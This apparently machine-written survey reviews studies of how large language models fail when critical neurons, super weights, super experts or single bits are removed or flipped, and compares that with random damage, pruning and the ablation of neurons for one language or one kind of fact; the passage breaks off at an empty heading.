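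### How critical neurons relate to super weights

In Llama-7B, masking output neuron 3968 of the down projection in layer 2 would remove the super weight and the 11,007 other weights in its row. If the model depends on the super weight rather than the others, the neuron is critical only because it contains that weight.

The four rows that Su and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B may well be the same as the four neurons that Qin and colleagues found. The counts match, and both teams point mainly to down projections, but neither checked whether the positions are the same.

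Su and colleagues also zeroed just the four weights, without the rest of their rows. When asked to solve 3x + 7 = 25, the damaged model repeated meaningless fragments such as "ssel". The Amazon team had zeroed the two largest weights of the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, and seen no effect, which left open whether it had any critical weights. The newer result shows that it has a few, but they are not its largest ones. They may not be super weights in the strict sense, because Su and colleagues removed all four together. If the joint-masking results carry over, the model would survive the loss of any one.

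### How many neurons a model has

Qin and colleagues report each critical set as a fraction of all neurons, and the figure of 1.1 billion neurons for a 72-billion-parameter model comes from such a fraction. For Llama-3.2-1B, they report that four neurons are 6.43 × 10⁻⁸ of the total, which implies that the model has about 62 million neurons.

The model's dimensions suggest how they calculated the implied total. Adding up the outputs of all seven matrices in each of its 16 layers, along with two intermediate results, gives 540,672 units, and the implied total is 115 times that. For Qwen2.5-72B, the same sum gives 9.9 million units, and multiplying by 115 gives the reported 1.1 billion. The same factor fits all eleven Llama and Qwen models in the study.

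The most likely explanation is that the study counted every unit once for each token of a sample text about 115 tokens long. The factor is 111 for Gemma models, which split text into tokens differently. However, the paper gives the length of its passage as 30 tokens, which does not fit this explanation.

By this count, Qwen2.5-72B has 9.9 million neurons, of which three are critical. If all three are in down projections, masking them disables about 89,000 weights.

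Other studies count only the units that feed the down projection as neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) gives 8,960 per layer in a 28-layer model, or 250,880 in total. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the same dimensions, but the fraction that Qin and colleagues report for it implies about 108 million neurons, 430 times as many.

In the same paper, masking a single neuron changed the model's loss on reasoning text by a median of 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding alone could cause. When the researchers ranked single neurons using two separate halves of their data, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.06. Critical neurons are therefore extreme exceptions, and for most of the others a ranking by individual importance is mostly noise.

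### Why the test scores fall to exactly zero

Qin and colleagues also ran seven tests on three models of about 70 billion parameters, before and after masking. After masking, every model scored exactly zero on every test. Random guessing would have scored higher on the two multiple-choice tests, earning about 10% on MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options, and 25% on GPQA-Diamond, which offers four.

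The marking explains this. On MMLU-Pro, the model had to write its choice in the exact form "The answer is (X)", and any other reply counted as wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, the marking program first rejected replies it classified as incoherent, then accepted a few other forms of answer. A damaged Llama-3.3-70B answers every question with a string of backslashes, so its replies don't contain even a guess.

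The scores of zero confirm that the models can no longer write a usable answer, but the models may still have the knowledge needed to choose one. To find out, the testers would have to compare the probabilities the models assign to the options.

Some of the other scores don't measure whether the answers were correct. For HumanEval, Qin and colleagues counted replies that contained recognisable code, whether or not it worked. For MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, they looked for signs of reasoning, such as "therefore" and arithmetic symbols, without checking the answer. The limits on reply length also lowered the intact models' scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B normally writes long chains of reasoning, but it had only 512 tokens for each MATH problem and scored 14.2%.

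### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer questions about images by passing each image through a vision encoder and converting the result into vectors that a language model processes alongside text. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested whether the fragile neurons are in the visual parts or the language model. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, whose language models each have about seven billion parameters.

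The researchers showed each system photographs of ten kinds of object, asked it to describe them, and masked neurons in order of estimated importance. They counted a system as completely collapsed when one further step of masking raised perplexity tenfold and the description no longer matched the image. They measured the match with the CLIP score, which compares an image with a text.

| Part of the language model masked | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP |
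|---|---|---|
| Gate projection | 5 neurons | 1,200 to 10,600 neurons |
| Down projection | 4 neurons | 1,000 to 14,400 neurons |

In LLaVA, masking the same neurons caused collapse for all ten objects. In InstructBLIP, the number of neurons that had to be masked depended heavily on the object, and photographs of trains required by far the most. Lu and colleagues describe even 1,200 neurons as a minute fraction, but they divide the number of neurons by the number of weights. Each gate neuron has 4,096 weights, so masking 1,200 neurons disables about five million weights, or 0.07% of the language model.

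Damage to the visual parts instead caused models to write text that didn't match the image, without a collapse in language. Lu and colleagues had to mask 17 to 30% of LLaVA's vision encoder before the model's descriptions stopped matching the images, and perplexity rose no more than about fivefold. InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which selects visual information for the language model, was easier to disrupt. Masking 30 to 150 of its 9,216 neurons was enough to cause the mismatch.

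LLaVA also declined less suddenly than its perplexity alone would suggest. As Lu and colleagues masked the first four gate neurons, perplexity stayed stable, but the CLIP score fell from 31 to 21 and odd fragments such as "archivi" appeared in the output. Masking the fifth caused complete failure. The sharp threshold that Qin and colleagues found may also be partly due to their reliance on perplexity.

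LLaVA's results agree well with those of the search for critical weights. Two of its four down-projection neurons are in layer 1. Su and colleagues found two critical weights in that layer, in two rows of one column, and zeroing only those two made LLaVA produce strings such as "OpOpquinquin". The other two neurons, in layer 30, may therefore be unnecessary for the collapse. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to find the smallest possible set.

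The same limitation could explain much of InstructBLIP's apparent robustness. Its language model is a version of Vicuna-7B, which derives from Llama-7B, the model that removing a single weight can ruin. Instruction tuning does not seem to move such weights, so masking the right neuron might be enough to ruin InstructBLIP too. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but for InstructBLIP they multiplied activation size by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the activation would affect the loss. That estimate can be poor when a huge activation disappears. Qin and colleagues found that ranking by gradient missed the critical neurons in all three of the large models they tried. The contrast between 5 and 1,200 neurons is therefore weak evidence that one design is safer than the other.

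Ranking neurons by activation size has also given mixed results. One team used it to find four critical neurons in LLaVA, but in Qin and colleagues' comparison, masking the top 1,000 neurons ranked this way raised perplexity only modestly. The two teams may have measured activation size differently. For example, averaging over a whole text would dilute a spike that occurs at only one token.

### Super experts

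In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends each token to only a few experts. Most experts can be removed individually with little effect, but Su and colleagues found a few exceptions, which they call super experts.

An expert counts as a super expert if it is in a layer where massive activations form and the largest value its down projection produces is both in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the highest in the model. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three experts qualify, with values of 744, 540 and 430. The next highest value is 63.5.

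Su and colleagues skipped the super experts whenever the router chose them. As a control, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts in the same layers. The table gives average test scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B appears twice because it can answer directly or reason at length first, and the two modes were scored on different tests.

| Model | Experts removed | Intact (%) | Super experts removed (%) | Random experts removed (%) |
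|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 68.97 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.18 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.51 |

Removing experts at random had almost no effect, so having fewer experts does not by itself explain the damage. In the two rows for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same experts were removed, but the model kept most of its score on easier, mainly multiple-choice tests and lost nearly all of it when it had to reason in writing. Its answers to mathematics problems began sensibly and then repeated the same sentences until they reached the length limit.

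The control is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1 because five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Each layer has 256 ordinary experts for every shared one, so a random selection would almost always consist of ordinary experts, which each handle only a small share of the tokens. Removing five shared experts is therefore a much larger intervention than removing randomly selected ones.

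A second control tested whether removing any expert with extreme outputs would cause similar damage. Some experts in the last layer also produce very large values, but removing three of them from Qwen3-30B-A3B left perplexity at 8.71, compared with 8.70 for the intact model. Removing such experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite also had little effect. Large outputs alone therefore do not make an expert critical, which matches the finding for the largest weights.

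The same three experts stood out in four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B from different stages of training, and on text ranging from program code to legal and medical documents. They are easy to overlook because the router strongly favours them for the first token but not for later tokens. According to *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), pruning that discards the least-used experts can remove super experts.

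### Single weights inside experts

Each expert contains millions of weights (about 176 million in Mixtral), so removing one is far cruder than removing a single weight. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) asked whether individual weights inside the experts are just as critical. Wesel adapted the spike search from the original super weight study to record each expert separately, and ran it on Qwen3 and three other mixture-of-experts models.

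All four models had activation spikes that pointed to candidate weights. Zeroing the candidates made Qwen3 incoherent, but the other three models still wrote normally. The critical weights in Qwen3 were in the three super experts that Su and colleagues had found. Su and colleagues later ran a similar test and located one weight in each expert, all in row 940, so all three write to the same channel of the residual stream. Without these weights, their model kept repeating "Wait, no, that's not."

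Wesel writes that removing a single weight is enough to cause the failure, but the examples show the model with all of its super weights removed. It is unclear whether removing just one would make Qwen3 fail.

The damaged model still scored above chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, when Wesel compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D. This suggests that some knowledge can survive even when a model writes nonsense. Qin and colleagues' study lacks this kind of measurement. Wesel used only 570 questions, so the scores are imprecise.

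How the model fails is also unsettled. Su and colleagues believe that a damaged model repeats itself because it can no longer predict where a text should end. But in Wesel's experiment, the damaged Qwen3 often ended its reply immediately at ordinary settings, and the probability of the end-of-message token had risen by 16%. To get longer samples, Wesel had to sample tokens much more randomly than usual, which probably made the output look worse. LLaVA also sometimes produced only end tokens after Lu and colleagues masked its critical neurons.

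Wesel also found that some spikes appeared with the single prompt from the original study but disappeared when results were averaged over 100 varied prompts. A search with one prompt may therefore be less reliable in mixture-of-experts models than in OLMo-1B, where 1,000 passages all produced the same spikes. A plausible reason is that different prompts can send tokens to different experts.

Wesel suggests that only Qwen3 was vulnerable because of its load balancing, a training penalty that discourages the router from overusing a few experts. Most models calculate the penalty on small groups of training examples, so the experts have to share the work evenly within each group. Qwen3 calculates it over a much larger batch, which lets experts specialise more. If a specialised expert fails, the model might have no substitute for it. Wesel did not test this hypothesis.

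Later work confirms that mixture-of-experts models differ in how much they depend on individual experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) applied Su and colleagues' search to three models and compared each suspected super expert with another expert from the same layer. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it found the same two super experts as Su and colleagues. Removing them lowered the average score on nine tests to 57.97%, compared with 66.83% when the control experts were removed. Removing only the stronger one lowered the average by 5.17 points, although perplexity rose only from 9.45 to 9.76. In OLMoE, removing the strongest candidate made a difference of only 0.17 points. Moonlight had no sudden jump in activations.

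The results for Moonlight agree with Wesel, who found no super weights in that model and suggested its unusual training algorithm, Muon, as another possible cause. Neither study tested this by training a model with and without Muon.

The evidence on load balancing is indirect, but it counts somewhat against the hypothesis. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite both have super experts, and both came out before the January 2025 paper that Wesel cites for Qwen3's method. Models can therefore probably develop critical experts without balancing over a large batch. Su and colleagues removed only whole experts from those two models, so such balancing might still make critical single weights more likely. A direct test would require training otherwise identical models with each kind of balancing, which Wesel considered too expensive.

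## Random damage compared with targeted damage

If a model collapses after losing three neurons, that would not show those neurons are especially important if removing any three had the same effect. Researchers check this by damaging parts at random, as Kovaleva and colleagues and Su and colleagues did on a small scale. Others have used larger controls to measure how much random damage a model can take and how often such damage makes it fail.

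### Masking neurons at random

Qin and colleagues masked up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters and averaged the perplexity over ten trials. Perplexity rose gradually, without the sudden jump that followed when they masked three to seven critical neurons.

If Qwen2.5-72B has 9.9 million neurons, a random thousand has about a one in a trillion chance of including all three critical ones. The control shows that a model can lose a thousand ordinary neurons and still work, but it was very unlikely to remove the critical set. Ten trials are also too few to rule out more likely failures from random removal. Even if the model still works after all ten, the true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

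Qin and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of three small models, this time masking neurons in the up projections. The table gives the mean perplexity and the standard deviation, which measures how much perplexity varied between trials.

| Model | Intact | 10 masked | 100 masked | 1,000 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.16 | 18.18 ± 0.02 | 18.37 ± 0.11 | 20.52 ± 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.92 | 17.92 ± 0.01 | 18.31 ± 1.15 | 112.84 ± 191.36 |
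| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.47 | 13.47 ± 0.00 | 13.79 ± 0.97 | 24.68 ± 18.98 |

Qin and colleagues write that no collapse occurred, but their figures for Llama-3.2-1B contradict this. They report a mean perplexity of 113 across trials, with a standard deviation of 191. Random masking rarely improves a model, so no trial can have ended far below the unmasked model's perplexity of 17.92, and the standard deviation can be this large only if some trials ended very badly. For example, if a fifth of the trials had reached a perplexity of 500 and the rest had stayed near 20, the mean would be 116 and the standard deviation 192. Whatever the exact mix, the worst trial must have reached at least about 490, well past the tenfold rise that Qin and colleagues count as collapse.

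Random masking can ruin a small model, at least when it removes a thousand neurons at once. Qin and colleagues did not trace these failures to particular neurons.

### Flipping bits at random

Liu and Chen did trace their failures. They stored the weights of OPT-125M as 8-bit integers and gave every bit a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. The model has 12 layers, each with four attention matrices of 768 × 768 weights and two feed-forward matrices of 768 × 3,072. That makes about 85 million weights, so the expected damage in each run is

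85 million weights × 8 bits × 0.0003 ≈ 204,000 flipped bits

Although about one weight in 400 changes, perplexity in most of the 500 runs stayed close to the intact model's value of about 25. It exceeded 100 in 26 runs and reached 6,442 in the worst.

Liu and Chen then ran 1,000 trials at the same rate on each of four larger models.

| Model | Bits flipped per run | Runs with perplexity above 100 | Highest perplexity |
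|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | about 204,000 | 5.2% | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 |

Llama-2-7B failed in one of 1,000 runs, each with more than 15 million randomly flipped bits. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size and had about as many bits flipped, failed 34 times, so size alone evidently doesn't make a model safe from random damage.

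This tolerance is also partly due to the number format. Flipping a bit can change an 8-bit integer by only a limited amount, but it can make a 16-bit floating-point weight extremely large.

### Tracing a collapse to one bit

A failed run of OPT-125M contains about 200,000 flips, and any one of them, or many acting together, could have caused the failure. To find the cause, Liu and Chen repeatedly narrowed down the set of responsible flips in representative failed runs, then applied the remaining flips one at a time to an otherwise intact model.

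Flipping a single bit raised the perplexity of OPT-125M from 25 to 2,480. Liu and Chen confirmed that flipping similar bits had the same kind of effect in Llama-2-7B, where perplexity rose from 5.18 to 21,800, and in Qwen2.5-7B, where it rose from 6.13 to 428,000. Each was the sign bit of a weight that multiplies an unusually large activation. In the integer format used for these weights, flipping the sign bit changes the value more than flipping any other bit.

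Because they traced only some of the failures, others could have come from combinations of flips. The failure rate still allows a rough estimate of how many fatal bits there are. If n bits can each ruin the model alone, a run avoids all of them with probability

(1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

OPT-125M survived 94.8% of its runs, which corresponds to about 180 fatal bits out of 680 million. The same calculation gives about 115 for Qwen2.5-7B and about 3 for Llama-2-7B. The Llama figure is based on a single failure and could easily be several times too high or too low. If combinations of bits caused some of the failures, the true numbers are smaller.

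Random trials can also miss the worst cases. The highest perplexity in 1,000 trials on Llama-2-7B was 934, but flipping one known bit raises the model's perplexity to 21,800. That bit has a 0.03% chance of flipping in any given trial, so there was a 74% chance that all 1,000 trials would miss it.

### The chance of hitting one critical weight

Random removal is even less likely to include a single critical weight in a large model. Llama-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, and Yu and colleagues found one whose removal ruins the model. If an experimenter removes k different weights at random, the chance that the critical one is among them is k divided by 6.7 billion.

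| Weights removed at random | Chance of removing the critical one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6.7 billion |
| 7,000 | 1 in 960,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 6,700 |
| 67 million (1%) | 1 in 100 |
| 3.35 billion (50%) | 1 in 2 |

If someone removed a million random weights from Llama-7B and repeated the experiment 500 times, with a new selection each time, they would have only a 7% chance of ever removing the critical weight. If they missed it, the results would suggest that the model has no such weakness.

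If a model has four critical weights and losing any one breaks it, removing 1% of its weights at random will break it about 4% of the time. If it breaks only when all four are removed, as with the four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, the chance falls to one in 100 million. This redundancy protects well against random damage, but it hardly hinders an attacker who knows where all four are.

Removing the critical weight raises the perplexity of Llama-7B from 5.67 to 1,211. If a single weight is removed at random, the chance of picking the critical one adds only about 0.0000002 to the expected perplexity, so averages over random removals almost completely hide such rare events.

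A larger average loss can be just as hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in three models that store their weights in half precision. When the flip hit a weight while the model was reading the prompt, average accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 76.31% to 74.93%. The average would fall this much if most flips did slight harm, or if about 2.7% of them reduced the model to guessing and the rest did nothing. The second explanation is plausible because one random flip in 16 hits the top exponent bit, and Huang and colleagues found that a few exponent bits cause most of the serious corruption. Liu and Chen's figures are more informative here because they include the share of failed runs and the worst result.

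### What absorbs ordinary damage

Spare capacity is a network's most basic protection against losing neurons. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, point out that there is no reason to expect a network with the minimum number of neurons for its task to tolerate losing any. Designers don't know that minimum, so they build larger networks than they need. Random errors also partly cancel, because some push a neuron's output up and others push it down.

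In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed a single attention layer from a language model, a later layer partly compensated for the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads.

Huang and colleagues found more recent evidence by corrupting activations in one layer at a time. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model with 32 layers, normally scores 85.20% on ARC. Corrupting activations in any one of the first 29 layers lowered its accuracy to between 81.26% and 82.21%, and corrupting them in any one of the last three lowered it to between 80.16% and 80.39%. They conclude that the early and middle layers naturally correct errors, but that too little computation remains in the final layers for this to happen.

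Faults in early layers still cause a drop of three to four points, so the correction is far from complete. It may also involve no active compensation. Every later block adds to the residual stream, so an early error can become a smaller part of the total without any layer responding to it. The experiment does not distinguish this dilution from the repair that McGrath and colleagues described.

Where a fault occurred within a layer mattered more. In the last layer, faults did the least harm in the gate and up projections and the most in the down projection. Down-projection faults lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 84.00% to 76.78% in Phi, from 82.13% to 72.13% in a DeepSeek model and from 85.01% to 74.58% in Gemma-7B.

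Huang and colleagues attribute this to the shapes of the matrices. They argue that expanding a vector spreads an error over many numbers, while compressing it concentrates the error. Another possible reason is that the down projection writes straight to the residual stream, while an error in the up projection must first pass through the down projection, whose weights are mostly small. Either way, the down projection, which contains the known super weights, also seems to be the matrix most sensitive to random faults in activations.

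### How much pruning a model tolerates

Engineers routinely prune billions of weights from language models to make them smaller, and they try to choose the weights whose removal will do the least harm. Removing a random half of Llama-7B's weights would remove its super weight half the time, but a good pruning method keeps it.

The choice of weights matters enormously. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) compares several methods on OPT-125M, whose perplexity is 27.60 when intact.

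| Pruning method | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | 200.3 | 3,855 | 6,513 |
| WANDA | 38.99 | 344.4 | 4,333 |
| SparseGPT | 36.98 | 233.6 | 6,987 |
| ELSA | 36.44 | 47.56 | 95.92 |
| ETAPS | 30.79 | 42.85 | 79.84 |

WANDA scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. A small weight can matter a great deal if its input is very large, and some of the largest weights turned out not to matter at all. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones, while ELSA and ETAPS adapt the model more extensively as they prune. In the larger OPT-1.3B, removing the smallest half of the weights gave a perplexity of 1,818, compared with 18.39 when WANDA chose the half to remove.

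Larger models also lose some accuracy when 50% of their weights are removed. *UniPruning* (2025) reports results for Llama-2-13B pruned by several methods, each of which removed two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some chips can exploit. The intact model averaged 58.2% on six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 31%. The average fell to 46.6% when the smallest weights were removed, 48.3% with WANDA, and 51.2% with the best method. These scores probably overstate the pruned models' abilities, since Wen and colleagues found that a pruned model can often still select an answer that it can no longer write. At 70%, removing the smallest weights and pruning with WANDA both raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude.

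A model can tolerate losing far more weights if it is trained again. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5,619 after SparseGPT removed 95% of its weights in a single step. Gradual pruning to the same level, combined with training on 524 million tokens, brought this down to 13.48. That is still more than twice the intact model's perplexity, but low for a model with one weight in 20 left. The result is weak evidence of resistance to sudden damage, because a model that loses weights while in use has no chance to adapt.

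Whole experts can also be removed in large numbers. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, removed half the experts from several mixture-of-experts models without further training. For each token the router sends to an expert, their method, REAP, multiplies the size of the expert's output by the weight the router gives it. It then averages these products for each expert and removes the experts with the lowest averages. The table compares REAP with removing the least-used experts and gives average scores in percent.

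| Model and type of test | Intact | Half removed by REAP | Half removed by usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, coding | 55.8 | 54.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiple choice | 72.1 | 50.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, coding | 63.6 | 61.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, multiple choice | 75.0 | 69.2 | 50.6 |
| Kimi-K2, coding | 63.1 | 62.4 | 5.6 |
| Kimi-K2, multiple choice | 78.0 | 64.3 | 43.9 |

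REAP can remove 3,072 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts with little effect on its programming, although Su and colleagues ruined the same model's written reasoning by removing three "super experts". REAP is unlikely to remove those three because their outputs are exceptionally large. Removing the least-used experts does not protect super experts in this way, and it nearly eliminated the coding ability of the two largest models. Lasby and colleagues did not test whether the loss of super experts was the reason.

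With REAP, multiple-choice scores fell further than coding scores in all three models, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found. This is probably because Lasby and colleagues ranked the experts mainly on programming examples, so experts that store general knowledge were less likely to be kept. When they used ordinary web text instead, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. How much a model can be pruned therefore depends on what it will be used for.

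### Networks with hubs

Systems that withstand random failures but not targeted attacks are well known in network science. Albert and Barabási's *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* reviews studies of networks such as the Internet, in which most nodes have few links and a small number of hubs have very many. Random failures mostly hit poorly connected nodes, and the network still works without them, but an attacker who removes the hubs destroys a large share of the links at once.

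For random failures, they give a formula for the fraction of nodes that has to disappear before the network breaks into small pieces:

critical fraction = 1 − 1 / (⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1)

Here k is the number of links a node has, ⟨k⟩ is its average, and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Hubs increase ⟨k²⟩ much more than ⟨k⟩, so they raise the critical fraction.

If a network has 1,000 nodes with an average of four links each, placed at random, the mean squared number of links per node, ⟨k²⟩, is 20, and the network breaks up after randomly losing 75% of its nodes. If 990 nodes instead have two links each and ten hubs have 202 each, the average is still four, but ⟨k²⟩ is 412 and the network breaks up only after randomly losing 99% of its nodes. However, removing just the ten hubs breaks this network apart, because the remaining nodes keep only about one link each.

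Real networks show a similar contrast. In a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, randomly removing up to 60% of the nodes did not change the average distance between those still connected. When the best-connected nodes were removed first, the network broke up after losing about 3% of its nodes.

Small neural networks seem to fit the analogy. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with only 1% of the possible links in their three main layers, or roughly 28,000. They removed links in three orders and averaged the results over 32 networks.

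| Order of removal | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | Steady decline, reaching its lowest level at about 80% removed |
| Largest weights first | Near-vertical drop, reaching its lowest level within a few percent |
| Smallest weights first | Little loss even at 80% removed |

Even the most damaging order required removing hundreds of links, whereas removing one particular weight ruins Llama-7B. The result for the largest weights does not apply to Llama-7B either, since removing 7,000 of its largest weights barely affected it.

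The more basic reason the analogy fails for transformers is that every neuron in a given matrix takes input from every channel, so none of them is a hub in the sense of having more links. The links differ in the size of the numbers that pass through them. Removing a few weights doesn't disconnect anything, and the residual stream would carry information past a block even if the whole block were removed. The damaged model still runs from start to finish but produces the wrong output.

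Hub theory also deals only with missing nodes. A corrupted weight stays in the network and can do more harm than a missing one by sending an enormous value to everything that follows. The analogy explains why a system can survive heavy random losses and still fail after a few targeted ones, but it can't predict which weights are critical or how many a model has.

### Bounds on the error from failed neurons

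El Mhamdi and colleagues worked on a theory that deals with the numbers themselves. They asked how far a network's output can move when some of its neurons stop working and send zero. For failures in one layer, and with all layers equally wide, their bound is approximately

error ≤ f × C × w × (K × N × w)ᵈ

where f is the number of failed neurons, C is the largest value a neuron can output, w is the largest weight, K is the steepest slope of the activation function, N is the number of neurons per layer and d is the number of layers between the failure and the output. The network tolerates the failures if this error is smaller than the margin its spare capacity provides.

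Suppose one neuron fails in a network with C = 1, w = 0.1, K = 1 and N = 20. If the neuron is in the last layer, the output can change by at most 0.1. Each additional layer the error passes through can double it, because 1 × 20 × 0.1 = 2, so a failure three layers earlier could change the output by up to 0.8. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that networks are more robust when their weights are small and evenly distributed.

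Tests of the theory used small random networks and networks that recognise handwritten digits. For a large language model, its bound on the error is far too loose to be useful. With 4,096 neurons per layer and a typical weight of 0.02, the bound allows each layer to multiply the error by about 82, and 30 layers to multiply it by more than 10⁵⁷. The bound also leaves out normalisation and the residual stream, both of which change how an error spreads.

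The bound's most relevant term for language models is probably C, since the neurons that Qin and colleagues found critical tend to have very large outputs. But the bound covers only neurons that go silent. A flipped exponent bit can push a neuron's output far above any value the intact network would produce, and C then no longer limits the damage.

To make their estimates less pessimistic, El Mhamdi and colleagues also used the average weight in each layer instead of the largest. This suits a network whose weights all matter about equally. But the super weight in Llama-7B is one of about 45 million weights in its matrix and barely affects the average, so such an estimate would not reveal it.

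## Removal that impairs one ability and spares the rest

The removals described so far mainly tested whether a model could keep working at all. Researchers have also tried to remove a single ability, such as writing Chinese or knowing who runs a company, while leaving the others intact. They disable thousands of neurons, far more than it takes to ruin a model, but they choose neurons that respond mainly when the model uses that ability.

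### Languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, searched Llama-2-70B for neurons that are active mostly in one or two languages. They counted the units that the gate projection feeds through its activation function, about 2.29 million in all. They ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through the model and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. Dividing each language's rate by the sum of all seven gives that language's share of the neuron's activity. From these shares they calculated an entropy score:

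score = −Σ share × log(share)

Scores range from 0, for a neuron active in only one language, to log 7 (about 1.95), for a neuron equally active in all seven. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, about 23,000, excluding any that were not often active in any language.

They then set one language's neurons to zero at a time and had the model answer everyday questions in six languages. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points the grades fell after each removal.

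| Neurons removed | Number | Intact score in that language | Points lost in that language | Average points lost in the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,153 | 4.30 | 1.84 | 0.48 |
| French | 6,082 | 4.19 | 1.69 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 3.51 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 3.70 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 4.16 | 1.32 | 0.62 |
| Japanese | 5,216 | 2.86 | 1.02 | 0.61 |

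Removing random neurons left the average score almost unchanged, although individual languages moved by up to 0.26 points in either direction. The choice of neurons therefore matters, but the damage also reached other languages, which lost 0.63 points on average, compared with 1.39 points for the target language. Removing the Vietnamese neurons even hurt Spanish and French slightly more than Vietnamese.

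Tang and colleagues describe the effect on other languages as negligible, but they base this on perplexity. As with pruned models, perplexity can miss damage that appears when a model generates its own text.

Removal may also impair something narrower than a whole language. When the model without its Chinese neurons was asked in simplified Chinese to describe the view from Mount Everest, it replied in traditional characters mixed with English. The reply was still about standing on the summit, so the model had kept much of its Chinese but lost control over which script and language to write in.

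English has only 836 specific neurons by this measure. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model needs fewer because English dominates its training data. Alternatively, the model may use its English neurons for every language, which would give them high entropy and cause the method to miss them. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a Chinese version of Llama, which reasons mainly in Chinese whatever the input language and has notably few language-specific neurons. A model's main language may therefore be the hardest to remove without impairing the others.

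### Kinds of fact

Facts can be grouped by relation, such as the link between a company and its chief executive or between a star and its constellation. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether some neurons serve one relation regardless of the people or companies involved, using 12 relations in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.

Researchers measured how well each neuron's average output separated questions about one relation from questions about the others, and selected the 3,000 best neurons for each relation. They counted each output of all three feed-forward matrices as a neuron, so the 7-billion-parameter model has 835,584 neurons and each set is 0.36% of the total. They then set these neurons to zero and asked 50 new questions per relation, about subjects not used in the selection.

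Accuracy fell notably for most relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons made little difference in ten draws. Accuracy fell to zero only for the country of a landmark, in the larger model. The number of neurons needed to lower accuracy varied widely. In the smaller model, removing 50 lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but the model still correctly answered about 20% of questions about people's occupations after losing 50,000.

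The neurons also compensate for one another, as the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B do. Across the 12 relations, Liu and colleagues found 103 questions that the smaller model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. When they removed only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model failed 25 of these questions, so most of the failures required removing both groups.

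Average accuracy on the other relations stayed stable until the researchers had removed 3,000 to 10,000 neurons. Removing 50,000 seldom brought it near zero. The exception was the 50,000 neurons most associated with company headquarters, whose removal made accuracy collapse on every relation. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of these neurons support text generation in general. The 50,000 are 6% of all neurons, so they could easily include the one that carries the model's super weight, and losing that neuron would be enough to explain the collapse.

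Some removals appeared to help. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose in five of the 11 cases where neurons for another relation were removed. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that neurons for one relation can interfere with another. But with 50 questions, one changed answer moves accuracy by two points, and chance would produce some small gains even if the removals had no real effect.

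The experiment shows that damage to one relation can largely spare the others. Because each answer was only two tokens long, the experiment doesn't show whether the model could still write well.

### Grammar

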